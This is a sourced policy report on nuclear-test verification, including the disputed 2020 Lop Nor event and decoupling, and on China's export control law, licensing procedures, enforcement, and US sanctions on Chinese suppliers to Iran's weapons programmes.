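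In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data" from its monitoring stations. All five certified stations had stopped transmitting in 2018. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, quotes a CTBTO spokeswoman as saying that data stopped after certification ended, while the organisation negotiated contracts with the Chinese operators. The two sides finished negotiating in August 2019, and all five stations resumed transmitting. The spokeswoman also said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019 (Fox Business, *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*).

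Kimball considers the interruption a normal part of certifying stations. The CTBTO had no obvious reason to protect China, and its account fits the timing. Short failures are routine, as the world's certified primary seismic stations had an average data availability of about 88% in 2024. The interruption in China was more serious, since every certified station there stopped sending data for at least eight months because of a contract. China broke no binding duty that the CTBTO could enforce, and a future disagreement could have the same result.

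Beijing replied in general terms in 2020. Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, cited China's support for the treaty and its testing moratorium, and criticised the United States for saying it would not seek ratification.

### The accusation of February 2026

US officials had raised suspicions about Chinese testing before. In 2019 the State Department said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. In 2020 it cited digging and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nor, China's former test site in the western desert. Yet the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention Chinese tests, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

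On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had muffled explosions to hide them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. A former senior US official told CNN that the government had declassified the information (Hansler and Atwood 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*).

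Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence. He said a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Makanchi belongs to the CTBTO's network, so China could not have kept this signal from the organization by switching off its own stations.

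Floyd answered the accusation twice. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) published his statement that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw gave a time for the alleged explosion, a second statement from the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Their coordinates were roughly 60 km apart. Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause. The statements are compatible, because the network can record a tremor without providing enough data to identify its cause. But two events do not easily match Yeaw's account of a single explosion, unless one of them had a different cause.

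Independent specialists were also cautious:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a signal from the Lop Nor region at the same time. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its sideways shear waves, as one would expect from an explosion. But some earthquakes look similar, and only one station had a good recording. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test.
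- Satellite images were inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from a Washington research institute. CSIS found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake that day, but it was about 200 km from the site and came 80 minutes after the alleged test.
- Kitov, a seismologist, reprocessed the network's data for 21–23 June 2020 by searching for signals that resembled earlier events. He found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day and probably came from mines and other industry. He did not identify any as a nuclear test.

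*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the US claim by 17 February. The public evidence indicates a small seismic event in the Lop Nor region that could have been an explosion, but it does not establish that there was a nuclear test. The United States may have better intelligence that it has not released.

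### Very small and muffled explosions

The CTBTO expects the network to identify a nuclear test anywhere if its yield is above about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. At known test sites, analysts can detect much smaller explosions by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier explosions. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that this method could detect explosions of a few tons or less.

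Identifying an event as a nuclear test is harder than detecting it. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nor. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those from local earthquakes than those from past nuclear tests. The signal Yeaw described was two magnitude units smaller, so its waves had about a hundredth of the amplitude. Distant stations may record nothing useful from an event that small.

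A state can shrink the signal further by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The explosion then pushes less sharply on the surrounding rock and sends out weaker waves. According to a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites, the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the factor for hard rock is 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would look like an explosion of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in hard rock.

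Decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, has drawbacks. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would require a cavity about 40 metres across. A long tunnel is easier to dig but reduces the signal by a factor of only five to ten. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, and radionuclide stations might then detect it. Thick salt would contain the gas better, but China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock. The tester also cannot know beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the explosion.

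The National Academies judged that even test explosions under 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear test in a tunnel, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

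### China's reply

China denies the accusation completely. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued on 11 February that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the US claim is groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). That overstates the case, because Floyd also said in that statement that the network could not reliably detect tests below about 500 tonnes, so finding no identifiable test does not rule out a smaller one.

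Chinese officials also accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. They had some grounds for suspicion, since President Trump had called in October 2025 for US testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that decision just before he accused China. In August 2026 Yeaw argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). But the accusation could still be true even if it was politically motivated, and China denied it without commenting on the two seismic events (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*).

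### Why inspectors cannot visit Lop Nor

Once the treaty is in force, members in this kind of dispute can ask each other for clarification and request an on-site inspection to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas and signs of an underground cavity, which seismic stations cannot detect. The CTBTO already trains inspectors and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, but it has no authority to send them to a real site until the treaty is in force.

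For the treaty to take effect, all 44 countries named in its Annex 2 must ratify it. Nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. If China ratified, inspections still could not begin until the other eight did too. The United States, which would presumably want an inspection of Lop Nor, said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

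China could still invite foreign experts to Lop Nor. Kimball reported in 2020 that several specialists had suggested measures of this kind for Chinese, Russian and American test sites, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira made a similar proposal in 2026. A visit now would reveal less than one in 2020, because the physical evidence of a small test becomes harder to find over time.

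## The agencies that license sensitive exports

The Ministry of Commerce licenses most of China's dual-use exports, while other offices license arms, nuclear goods and controlled chemicals. This division matters because an office cannot object to an application it never sees. In the ring magnet case, the Foreign Ministry did not know about the sale, and the nuclear regulator was part of the company whose subsidiary sold the magnets.

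### Who decides what

The table takes the division of work from *China's Export Controls* (2021), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, and the approval rules from the law and regulations. The Central Military Commission (CMC) takes part through its Equipment Development Department.

| Goods | Office that licenses them | Other offices in the review | Approval in the gravest cases |
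|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) | State Council, alone or with the CMC |
| Missile-related dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | Defence industry authority, CMC department | State Council, alone or with the CMC |
| Biological dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | Agriculture ministry, National Health Commission | State Council, alone or with the CMC |
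| Chemical dual-use goods outside the 1995 regulations | Ministry of Commerce | None named | State Council, alone or with the CMC |
| Commercial encryption | Ministry of Commerce | State Cryptography Administration | State Council, alone or with the CMC |
| Controlled chemicals | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reviews the export; Ministry of Commerce issues the licence | Ministry of Commerce also helps to choose the exporters | State Council, for all Category 1 exports |
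| Nuclear goods | Ministry of Commerce, after approval by the CAEA | Defence industry authority for nuclear material; Foreign Ministry in important cases | State Council |
| Arms | Defence industry authority and CMC department, each for its own share | Foreign Ministry | State Council and CMC, for all major exports |

The Foreign Ministry issues no licences, but it is one of six bodies that consult on dual-use applications. The others are the two ministries in the table, the defence industry authority, the CAEA and the CMC department. Customs officers check licences at the border for every kind of goods and can hold a shipment, but they do not decide who gets a licence.

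The State Council's 2024 dual-use regulation is less specific than the white paper about who handles licensing. It names only the Ministry of Commerce, which can review applications alone or with "relevant national departments". The ministry can therefore bring in a new partner without a rule change, but outsiders cannot tell which offices examined a particular sale. The ministry also promotes trade, so it has a reason to favour approval that the Foreign Ministry and the military may not share.

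Arms exporters face more checks than companies selling dual-use goods, which normally apply only once. Only accredited companies may sell arms abroad, and there were 11 in 2012, according to *Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a report for the UK Foreign Office. An arms company needs approval for the proposed sale, then approval for the contract, and finally a licence for the shipment. The contract has no effect until officials approve it.

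### One dual-use application

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer wants to sell a filament-winding machine to a foreign company that makes gas cylinders. The machine wraps carbon fibre around a mould, and a missile programme could use it to make rocket motor casings.

Under the 2024 regulation, the manufacturer must first work out whether the machine matches an entry on the control list. If it cannot tell, it can send the machine's performance figures and main uses to the Ministry of Commerce and ask. The regulation abolished the requirement to register as a dual-use exporter, according to gov.cn, the central government's website.

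The manufacturer sends its application to the provincial commerce department, which passes it to Beijing. The application includes the contract, a technical description or test report, proof of identity for the people responsible, and documents on the buyer and the intended use. The Ministry of Commerce can require the buyer's government to issue or certify those last documents.

The ministry would probably consult the defence industry authority and the CMC department because the machine could be used in missiles. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires officials to consider national security, China's international commitments, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the buyer and the exporter's record. It does not rank these factors, so officials can reach different conclusions from the same file.

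The ministry can also ask outside experts for advice, for example on whether the machine is more precise than a maker of gas cylinders needs. Their opinions do not bind the ministry. Experts must keep the information confidential and can lose their advisory role for breaking the rules.

The table shows the time limits in the 2024 regulation.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer on whether an item needs a licence | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |
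| Decision on a licence | 45 working days after the ministry accepts the application |
| Technical classification, expert advice and site visits during the review | Not counted in the 45 days |
| Cases that go to the State Council or the CMC | None |
| Sales to a buyer on the ministry's watchlist | None |
| Request for a minor change to a licence | 20 working days |

Forty-five working days is about nine weeks, but a difficult case can take much longer because the ministry can pause the count while it seeks advice or visits the buyer. Routine cases have become quicker. The ministry moved dual-use licensing online in July 2021, which the white paper says saved five to seven days.

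If the ministry refuses the application, it must tell the manufacturer in writing. The manufacturer can ask for an administrative review, but China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) makes the result final. This appears to rule out an appeal to the courts.

If the ministry approves the sale, its licensing bureau or a local commerce office issues the licence. The ministry's draft licensing measures of September 2025 list 37 such offices and bar them from changing the terms the ministry set. A standard licence covers one export to one buyer and lasts up to a year. Exporters with effective internal controls and regular customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated exports for up to three years.

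The manufacturer's duties continue after the machine leaves China. It must report on shipping, arrival, installation and use, and stop exporting if it learns that the buyer or purpose may have changed. The ministry can check how the buyer uses the machine, which the 2002 biological regulations did not provide for. The ministry cannot enter a foreign factory without permission, but it can put an uncooperative buyer on its watchlist. Anyone selling to that buyer must then submit a risk assessment and cannot use a general licence.

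If a foreign government asks to visit a Chinese company about export controls, the company must report the request immediately and may not agree without the ministry's consent. Serious violations carry fines of 500,000 to 3 million yuan. The rule concerns requests from governments, so it does not appear to affect OPCW inspections, which companies must accept under the chemical rules.

### Where officials can disagree

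If customs officers have evidence that a shipment without an export licence might need one, they must question the exporter and can ask the Ministry of Commerce to classify the goods. They hold the shipment until the ministry decides. Officers have to notice that something about a shipment is suspicious, but they do not need to be experts in goods such as carbon fibre machinery.

During the licence review, the Foreign Ministry might object to the destination while the Ministry of Commerce considers the buyer reliable. Neither the 2020 law nor the 2024 regulation has a procedure for settling such a dispute, and neither sets a voting rule or gives any department an explicit veto. Since the Ministry of Commerce makes the formal decision, a department that objects has to persuade it or get the case sent to a higher authority.

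Officials must refer a dual-use sale to the State Council, or to the State Council and the CMC, if it would have a "significant impact on national security and national interests". The regulation does not define "significant", so departments could disagree about which sales meet this test. A national coordination mechanism for export controls handles major questions, but the regulation does not name its members or describe how it reaches decisions. A separate joint meeting of ministries handles chemical weapons matters.

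Huang reported in 2012 that disputes over controversial arms sales had become more common, and that the State Council and the CMC settled those the departments could not resolve. His example is a 2008 arms shipment to Zimbabwe that became known as the "ship of shame". China finally cancelled the deal, which Huang takes as evidence that the military does not always win. This is only one case, and the shipment had already caused an international scandal. A dispute over a less publicized export, such as a machine tool, might never reach the State Council.

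### From separate rules to one regulation

By the end of 2002 China had seven sets of export rules. Each had its own list, and the rules on unlisted goods differed from set to set. A company whose product had both nuclear and missile uses had to check more than one set.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Export Control Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. The law set common rules for licences, lists and investigations, and raised the legal basis of export control from State Council regulations to a statute.

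It also introduced a broader catch-all control, which requires exporters to get a licence for an unlisted item if they know, should know or have been told by the authorities that it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or endanger national security. The 2002 missile and biological regulations had covered unlisted items only if the buyer would use them "directly" in a weapons programme.

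Officials can still place temporary controls on unlisted goods with the approval of the State Council, or of the State Council and the CMC. The 2020 law limits such a control to two years before officials must review it, and the 2024 regulation allows at most two extensions, so a control can last no more than six years. Temporary controls could last much longer before these rules. In 2003 the government announced a temporary export control on tributyl phosphate, a solvent that can separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the announcement did not lapse until 1 December 2024, according to ChemRadar.

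The old regulations remained in force under the new law for four years because the government had not yet written detailed rules to replace them. It published a draft in April 2022, according to *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例」が公布、12/1施行（速報）* (2024), an article from CISTEC, a Japanese trade control centre. CISTEC and nine other Japanese industry groups submitted joint comments. Premier Li Qiang signed the final regulation on 30 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 December. The table shows what happened to the earlier rules.

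| Earlier rules | Status after 1 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear dual-use export regulations, 1998 | Repealed |
| Missile export regulations, 2002 | Repealed; complete missiles and rockets moved to the arms export list |
| Biological export regulations, 2002 | Repealed |
| Measures on exports of certain chemicals and equipment, 2002 | Repealed |
| Controlled chemicals regulations, 1995 | In force; the 2020 law and 2024 regulation cover matters they leave out |
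| Nuclear export regulations, 1997 | In force |
| Arms export regulations, 1997 | In force |
| Dual-use licensing measures, 2005 | Still in force at the end of 2025 |

Article 50 of the 2024 regulation lists the four sets of rules it repeals. Other provisions confirm that the controlled chemicals and arms regulations remain in force. The nuclear export regulations also remain in force, since the Ministry of Commerce's September 2025 draft requires exporters of nuclear material to apply under them. That draft would replace the 2005 licensing measures, but the ministry's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), a catalogue of goods that need licences, still cited them on 31 December 2025.

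The repeal changes less for missiles than it appears to, because exporters of complete missiles already had to follow the arms export regulations. The transfer covers everything in Part I of the missile list, including space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, so China now lists some civilian rockets as military products.

The reform also left responsibility for chemicals divided. In 2012 Huang described one office handling chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention and another, in the Ministry of Commerce, handling other chemicals and equipment. That division remains. Under the September 2025 draft, the industry ministry would also punish illegal exports of controlled chemicals.

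### The single control list

The new dual-use list came out on 15 November 2024. The commerce and industry ministries, customs and the State Cryptography Administration issued it jointly, according to ChemRadar's *List of Dual-Use Items Subject to Export Control of the People's Republic* (2024). The new list replaced those attached to the four repealed sets of rules, along with more than ten separate announcements.

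China's dual-use control list has about 700 items in ten industry sectors, with five types of item in each. Every item has a five-character code, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *China releases consolidated dual use items control list*. The codes partly follow the US system, according to *China's dual-use export control regulations* by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service. They should help exporters identify controlled goods, because customs codes group goods for tariffs and often put sensitive and harmless versions of a product under the same number.

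The government presented the list as a reorganisation. ChemRadar's *China Unveils List of Dual-Use Items Subject to Export Control* reports that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the list did not change the scope of the controls. If so, the new list matches the supplier regimes' lists about as well as the old ones did.

### How closely China's lists match those of the supplier regimes

The UK-funded comparison dates from 2012, when China belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is the supplier regime for conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

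Huang found China's arms list almost identical to Wassenaar's munitions list. China's list had 14 categories, from light weapons to military satellites, and was more detailed than the UN's register of conventional arms. The main gap was in dual-use goods, where China covered only part of Wassenaar's core list. Chinese officials said a new dual-use list would appear in late 2012, but China did not publish a unified list until twelve years later. Shortly before it did, CISTEC observed that China had never issued a unified list covering Wassenaar-type dual-use goods.

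Huang judged China's missile export rules to be fairly comprehensive and in some areas stricter than the MTCR guidelines. This is consistent with the Arms Control Association's view that the 2002 list was virtually identical to the MTCR Annex. Huang also said the regulations include a presumption of denial, but their text does not contain one.

Most of the evidence so far comes from the Chinese government. The 2021 white paper claims that China updates its nuclear lists "in sync with" those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This is plausible, because China is a member and its original 1997 list of nuclear goods was identical to the group's. On missiles, the white paper claims only that China referred to the MTCR guidelines and annex when it wrote its rules. It reports five rounds of talks with the MTCR, five with Wassenaar and six with the Australia Group, but none led to membership.

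Supplier regimes revise their lists as technology changes, so a Chinese list that matched theirs in 2002 can become outdated. The Foreign Ministry mentions updating the biological list in 2006 and the chemical list in 2022. If China made no other changes before 2024, the biological list is more likely than the chemical list to have gaps compared with the Australia Group's current one. The gap in Wassenaar dual-use goods has probably narrowed, because the single list absorbed controls that the Ministry of Commerce had announced separately. But the reorganisation left the scope of the controls unchanged, so it is unlikely to have closed the gap.

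Two control lists of different lengths could cover the same goods, because one entry may cover a whole class of machines and another a single chemical. The number of items is therefore weak evidence of restraint, although the Ministry of Commerce spokesperson presented it that way, saying that 700 was far fewer than in other major countries. A reliable comparison would have to match the technical thresholds entry by entry, such as the precision at which a machine tool needs a licence.

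## Enforcement and US sanctions on Chinese firms

Licensing rules and control lists work only on exporters who apply for licences. Officials have to find and punish those who don't. In 2005 the Arms Control Association called enforcement the weakest link in China's export control system. China discloses very little about its enforcement, and most of what outsiders know about particular cases comes from the United States, which has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies since 1991.

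### Penalties, staff and published cases

The penalties for unlicensed exports are now heavy on paper, with fines far larger than those in the 2002 biological regulations. Under the 2020 Export Control Law, officials confiscate a company's income from these exports and fine it five to ten times the value of the illegal business. If that value is below 500,000 yuan, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000). Officials can also refuse the company licences for five years and ban the responsible managers from exporting for the same period.

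The law also covers people who knowingly provide transport, finance, customs or online sales services for an illegal export. This closed a gap that the Arms Control Association noted in 2005, when the Ministry of Commerce did not recognise brokers as parties to an export. It was unclear then whether China banned brokering or left it unregulated.

It is much harder to tell how often officials impose these penalties. In 2004 China announced for the first time that two chemical companies had broken export control rules, but did not explain what they had done or how it had punished them. It also published no figures at the time for licence applications, refusals, prosecutions or uses of the catch-all control. The State Council Information Office described the enforcement system at length in its 2021 white paper but mentioned no cases or fines.

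China may do more to enforce its commitments than it discloses. In 1998 its officials stopped a sale of hydrogen fluoride to Iran, and this became public because American officials had complained about the deal. Quiet intervention can stop a shipment, but it does not warn other exporters, and outsiders cannot tell how often it happens.

Staffing figures are also of limited use as a measure of enforcement, because most of the 46,000 officials in Chinese customs in 2005 dealt with ordinary trade. Some posts had large X-ray machines, while others lacked basic equipment. Unnamed Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that Dandong, on the North Korean border, could not scan vehicles or large containers. Hong Kong, which runs its own customs service, was much better prepared. In 2009 the head of the OPCW called Hong Kong's tracking of scheduled chemicals "exemplary", according to the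 Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012).

Customs, the police, prosecutors, local governments and the Ministry of Commerce also shared responsibility for punishing violations, and which of them could claim a case depended on which law the exporter had broken. The ministry created a dedicated enforcement team only in 2014, twelve years after the main export regulations. The team investigates cases, and the authorities can seal premises, seize goods, check bank accounts and enter a violation in a company's credit record. The white paper does not give the team's size.

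The government has put more visible effort into teaching companies the rules. According to the State Council Information Office, about 30,000 people a year attended more than 20 training sessions and seminars. The Ministry of Commerce first issued guidance on internal compliance programmes in 2007 and expanded it in 2021 to nine elements, including risk assessment, customer screening, audits and record-keeping. Setting up such a programme can lead to a general licence, which is an incentive for regular exporters but not for small traders who plan to evade the rules.

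Chinese officials disagreed about this emphasis in 2005. Some argued that the published rules left companies no excuse and that stiff penalties would deter other firms. Others thought exporters first needed much more help recognising sensitive goods.

China can also check what happens to goods after export. It has verified the end users of controlled chemicals in several countries, but the white paper names only Germany, Spain, South Korea and Japan. All four have developed export control systems of their own, so these checks give little reassurance about sales to Iran.

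### How US sanctions work

The United States has several overlapping laws and lists for penalising foreign companies that it accuses of helping weapons programmes:

- A 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons stops the US government buying from a sanctioned company and bars its products from the United States, for at least a year.
- The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 lets the president penalise any foreign company or person who sends Iran goods that could help it develop these weapons or missiles. Penalties under it in January 2002 ran for two years, according to the Arms Control Association.
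- The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals cuts companies and people off from the US market and from most dollar payments.
- The Commerce Department's Entity List requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell to a listed company.

None of these measures requires a trial. Officials decide, often based on secret intelligence, that a company has done something the law penalises, and they publish its name. The US government can waive some sanctions for diplomatic or security reasons, as it did for Chinese companies in the November 2000 missile deal.

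The effect of US sanctions on a Chinese firm depends on its ties to the United States. A factory that sells nothing to Americans loses little from an import ban. A Treasury listing is more serious because banks around the world settle dollar payments through American banks, and many of them refuse to deal with anyone on the list.

### The 1997 sanctions over chemicals for Iran

On 21 May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese citizens, two Chinese companies and one company in Hong Kong, which was still under British rule. The companies were the Nanjing Chemical Industries Group, Jiangsu Yongli Chemical Engineering and Technology, and Cheong Yee. The U.S. State Department's *Imposition of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation Sanctions on Foreign Entities* (1997) lists the names and legal penalties, but not the shipments, dates or quantities.

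In a statement included in the Acronym Institute's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997), a spokesman said that the eight had exported precursors, production equipment or technology, and had "knowingly and materially" helped Iran's chemical weapons programme. He also said that the United States had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Officials told the Wisconsin Project, an American research group, that most of the shipments were precursors for mustard gas or nerve agents (*China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*). All these chemicals were on the Australia Group's lists.

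The two mainland companies said the charges were "absolutely drawn from the air", and the Chinese and Iranian governments also denied them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Applies Sanctions for Chemical Sales* (1997) estimates that the sanctions affected about $2 million of trade a year. They were therefore mainly a public warning, and the State Department said it hoped they would encourage China to improve its export controls.

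In 1997, China had its 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, but it did not issue its measures on other chemicals and equipment until 2002. Some of the exports might therefore have needed no licence under Chinese law. Without details of the goods, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies evaded China's rules or the rules did not cover the sales.

The United States later accused some of the same exporters of further violations. It sanctioned Jiangsu Yongli in June 2001 and July 2002, according to Iran Watch's *Jiangsu Yongli Chemical Engineering and Technology Import-Export Corporation*. By July 2002 it had penalised Q. C. Chen, one of the five men, four times, according to the Arms Control Association. If the allegations were correct, neither American penalties nor Chinese officials had stopped him in five years.

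In February 2015 the State Department waived the 1997 sanctions on the Nanjing group and Jiangsu Yongli. Its *Waiver of Chemical and Biological Weapons (CBW) Proliferation Sanctions* (2015) justifies the decision as important to US national security. It does not clear the companies of the original charge or state that they had reformed.

### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, set up the trading company LIMMT in the north-eastern port of Dalian in 1998. American officials came to regard him as a principal supplier of Iran's ballistic missile programme. They accused him of supplying goods including graphite, high-strength steel, aluminium alloys, and gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure a missile's motion.

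The United States first sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, and the Treasury listed it in 2006 and Li in 2009. Li created new companies soon after the United States sanctioned old ones. For *Wanted* (The Diplomat, 2014), two researchers at King's College London compared US lists with Chinese company registers. They matched the 26 company names in the latest US indictment to only 12 documented companies, which shared addresses, telephone numbers and email accounts.

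The confusion over names made it harder for China to act. American officials several times asked Beijing to take action against companies that had closed or had never existed. Chinese companies do not have to register an English name, so an official may not be able to identify the right business from a translated name on an American list.

In April 2014 the U.S. Justice Department announced seven federal charges against Li, including sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud. Prosecutors alleged that since 2006 his front companies had made more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth over $8.5 million in total. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. No American court has tried him, so the charges remain allegations.

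American prosecutors could not arrest Li, but they seized about $6.9 million of his money through Chinese banks' accounts at American banks. His companies used these Chinese banks, which kept the accounts to handle dollar payments. US law allows prosecutors to seize money from such an account if they have good reason to believe that the foreign bank holds an equivalent sum subject to forfeiture. The prosecutors did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing.

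According to The Diplomat, the Chinese authorities stopped Li from registering companies in his own name in 2008, so he used the details of his mother, other relatives and possibly associates. Chinese officials also claimed to have conducted a complex investigation involving several departments. Yet the researchers found little or no enforcement against him in ten years.

Lee was also more than a middleman. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) reports that Sinotech Dalian, a company in his network, had a large factory outside Dalian and advertised graphite that exceeded the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds. Such graphite can line rocket nozzles and form the nose tips of missile warheads. Chinese inspectors could have found the factory without American intelligence, because it had its own website, but they would have needed evidence that it was exporting to Iran without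 a licence.

*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018), a study of Chinese court, company and trade records, reported that Li was still active in China in October 2018. A 2023 German documentary suggested that China had jailed him in 2019. Krzyzaniak considers the evidence circumstantial. It consists mainly of a neighbour's account, a brother who could not reach him, a deleted Wikipedia edit and the sudden silence of American officials.

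In *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, Arnold and Salisbury (2023) think a secret deal between the two governments probably led to his imprisonment. Even if China did jail him, the reason is unknown and could have been tax or fraud offences rather than exports.

Li's business apparently continued without him. In May 2023 the U.S. Justice Department announced charges against an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao. Prosecutors alleged that Qiao used Sinotech Dalian to supply graphite to Iran from at least March 2019 until September 2022. When the documentary's crew entered the factory in August 2021, they found rusting machinery and nobody at work. But Krzyzaniak cites a satellite image from two months later that shows a truck, and company records that showed at least eight employees in 2023. Li's younger brother owned 76% of the company.

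### Propellant ingredients in 2025

More recent cases involve ordinary industrial chemicals. On 29 April 2025 the United States sanctioned a network that it accused of buying sodium perchlorate and dioctyl sebacate in China for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Iran Watch's *New Sanctions Targeting Iran’s Ballistic Missile Program* (2025). The sanctions covered five companies in China, and one company and six people in Iran, according to The Algemeiner's *US Targets China, Iran-Based Firms in Fresh Iran Sanctions*.

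In a separate action, the US Treasury described purchases of sodium chlorate, sodium perchlorate and sebacic acid from China for Parchin Chemical Industries, part of Iran's Defense Industries Organization. Manufacturers turn sodium chlorate into sodium perchlorate and then into ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen that solid rocket fuel needs to burn. They turn sebacic acid into dioctyl sebacate, which keeps the fuel flexible. The Defense Industries Organization had also been one of Li's customers, according to the Justice Department. Iran Watch's *Treasury Disrupts Iran’s Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* reproduces the Treasury's account.

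These chemicals are hard to control with a list. The Treasury describes ammonium perchlorate as controlled by the Missile Technology Control Regime, but sodium perchlorate only as an ingredient for making it. If China's list makes the same distinction, an exporter of sodium perchlorate needs a licence only under the catch-all rule, which depends on what the exporter knew or should have known. Paper mills use sodium chlorate to make bleach, and factories use sebacic acid in plastics and lubricants, so it is hard to infer a buyer's purpose from the product alone.

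An exporter could at least check the customer, because the United States had listed Parchin in 2008. But a buyer can hide behind a trading company, and the American accusations concern procurement networks rather than direct orders from a missile factory. Repeated large orders from Iran would be a stronger warning sign than any single shipment. Customs officials can see shipments from many exporters, so they are better placed than one seller to notice such a pattern.

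Two weeks after the April designations, the United States sanctioned more people and companies, mainly in China and Hong Kong, over materials for making carbon fibre. This time the State Department claimed that "the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] and China-based companies" were supporting Iran (Iran Watch, *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals*, 2025). In 1997 it had explicitly said that it had no evidence of government involvement.

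### What the number of sanctions measures

The table shows selected rounds of sanctions. Its figures are counts of names on American lists, not of exporters or shipments. Some rounds also included companies and people from other countries.

| Date | Chinese and Hong Kong names | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 8 | Chemical weapons precursors and equipment for Iran |
| January 2002 | 3 | Chemical and biological goods for Iran |
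| May 2002 | At least 6 | Weapons-related transfers to Iran |
| July 2002 | At least 9 | Chemical or biological weapons goods, and arms |
| April 2014 | 17 | Links to Li: 8 front companies and 9 suppliers |
| April 2025 | 5 | Missile propellant ingredients for Iran |

The three rounds of sanctions in 2002 added at least 18 Chinese names. Q. C. Chen was in all three, and at least three companies appeared more than once. The July list, which the Federation of American Scientists (2002) reproduces, also has five almost identical names for companies trading in machinery and electrical equipment. Some may be branches or different translations of the same company's name. Sanctions can also increase the count, as Li's case shows, because an exporter can respond to each listing by opening a new company, which the United States can then list too.

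Counting announcements instead of names gives a different result. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Obama administration sanctioned Chinese companies and people for weapons proliferation on 18 occasions between 2009 and January 2015. One announcement may cover a single broker or a dozen companies, so this count measures trade no better than a count of names does.

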